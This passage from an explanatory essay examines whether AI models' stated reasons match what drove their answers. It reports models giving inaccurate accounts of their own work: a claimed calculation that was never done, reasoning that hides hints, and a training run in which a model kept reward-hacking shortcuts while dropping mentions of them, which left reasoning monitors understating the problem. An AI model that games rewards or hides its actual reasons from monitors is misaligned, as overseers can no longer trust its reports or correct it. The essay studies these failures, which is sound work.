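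In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. They can see only part of what happens inside the model, so this is weaker evidence against Claude's account than finding a different process would be, such as the two routes in the addition example.

A model might learn to report its own calculations if developers trained it to. The two projects from August and November 2026 that trained models to report on themselves had them report on their behaviour, such as whether an edit would change an answer or whether the model had lied. A model could learn to predict which sums it will get wrong without being able to describe how it adds. To train it to describe its calculations, developers would need correct descriptions to compare with the model's. If they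 used traces, the model would learn to leave out whatever the traces miss.

### Written reasoning that omits the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this text can leave out what swayed the answer, even though its coming first makes it look more like a record of the decision than an explanation produced afterwards. For example, if a prompt contains several sample questions whose correct answer is always A, a model may choose A for the next question too and argue for it without mentioning the pattern.

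Newer models still have this problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models trained to reason at length seldom disclosed hints they had received, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers. Anthropic observed something similar by looking inside Claude. When Claude got a hint about the answer to a hard maths problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer, though a reader would see what looked like an ordinary calculation.

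Tapwal and colleagues tested whether labels affect language models that act as judges. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program, and gave reasons for its preference. The researchers kept the texts the same but removed the labels, swapped them, or added a meaningless official-looking badge. Both the verdicts and the reasons shifted towards the labels, although the reasons were supposed to be about the texts.

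They reduced this by making the judge work in a fixed order. It first wrote notes, with quotations, on accuracy, completeness and other criteria, and couldn't change them later. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and only after that ranked them. This is close to the record Langley wanted machines to keep. In principle, it stops the judge from choosing a winner and then finding evidence to match. But the judge still sees the label while it takes notes, so the label can affect which passages it quotes.

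Written reasoning could become less informative now that models can shape it on request. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could also keep things out of its reasoning, though having the ability doesn't show that it does so.

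Some reasoning may also never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A critic who read everything such a model wrote would see less of what led to its answer.

### A penalty for the wrong thing

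Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its stated reasons. Developers often have a program grade a model's work, and models find shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

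Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it was growing.

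The first and last rows measure different things. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts over a fixed number of tasks at the start of the run, and that actual shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of them did. It would have left 112 unmentioned at the start and about 459 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. So it probably still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but wrote much less about them. Someone reading the reasoning would still have caught many, though fewer than before.

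Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

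A model can learn to leave a shortcut out of its stated reasoning without any intention to deceive. Training makes behavior that gets better grades more common. If using a shortcut gets a lower grade when the reasoning mentions it, the model can improve its grade by dropping the mention, the shortcut or both. Dropping only the mention keeps the high grade that the shortcut earned, which the model might lose if it dropped the shortcut.

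### Critics who reward agreeable explanations

Critics can create the same incentive. Suppose a regulator fines every bank whose refusal letters mention a postcode. A bank could stop using postcodes, which might make its predictions worse, or it could keep using them and cite debts in its letters to people like Marta. Changing only the letters would cost the bank less unless somebody checks them against the model. The regulator might then find no postcodes in any letter, even though Marta's neighbours were still losing 40 points because of theirs.

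Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) show in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that even a request for good reasons can have this effect. They asked ten models to classify texts, for instance film reviews as positive or not, and then to edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. They counted an edit as a faithful explanation if the model's answer changed when it classified the edited text.

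Larger models did better, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The gain may come from skill at editing rather than self-knowledge, because larger models are also better at rewriting a good review as a bad one, and such a rewrite would change almost any competent reader's verdict. Kalyvas and colleagues would have to try the edits on other models to tell which.

In one version of the experiment, the model had to identify the main reasons for its answer before making its edits. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. A critic who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

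Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even though the answers were wrong. They propose treating such explanations as arguments for a person to assess, rather than as accounts of how the model decided. For example, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis, then decide herself.

That works for Alice's doctor, who can test each reason against the medical facts and her wishes, but not for someone the model has already refused. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to be able to contest automated decisions with these explanations, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, such as Marta's debt letter.

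A regulator that wants truthful letters has to make an honest letter cost the bank less than a misleading one. It could fine the bank for the postcode deduction however it came to light, reduce that fine if the bank's own letters had disclosed the deduction, and add a much larger fine if a letter had hidden it. The regulator would still have to test the model on altered applications from time to time, because a bank that never expects a check has little reason to fear the larger fine.
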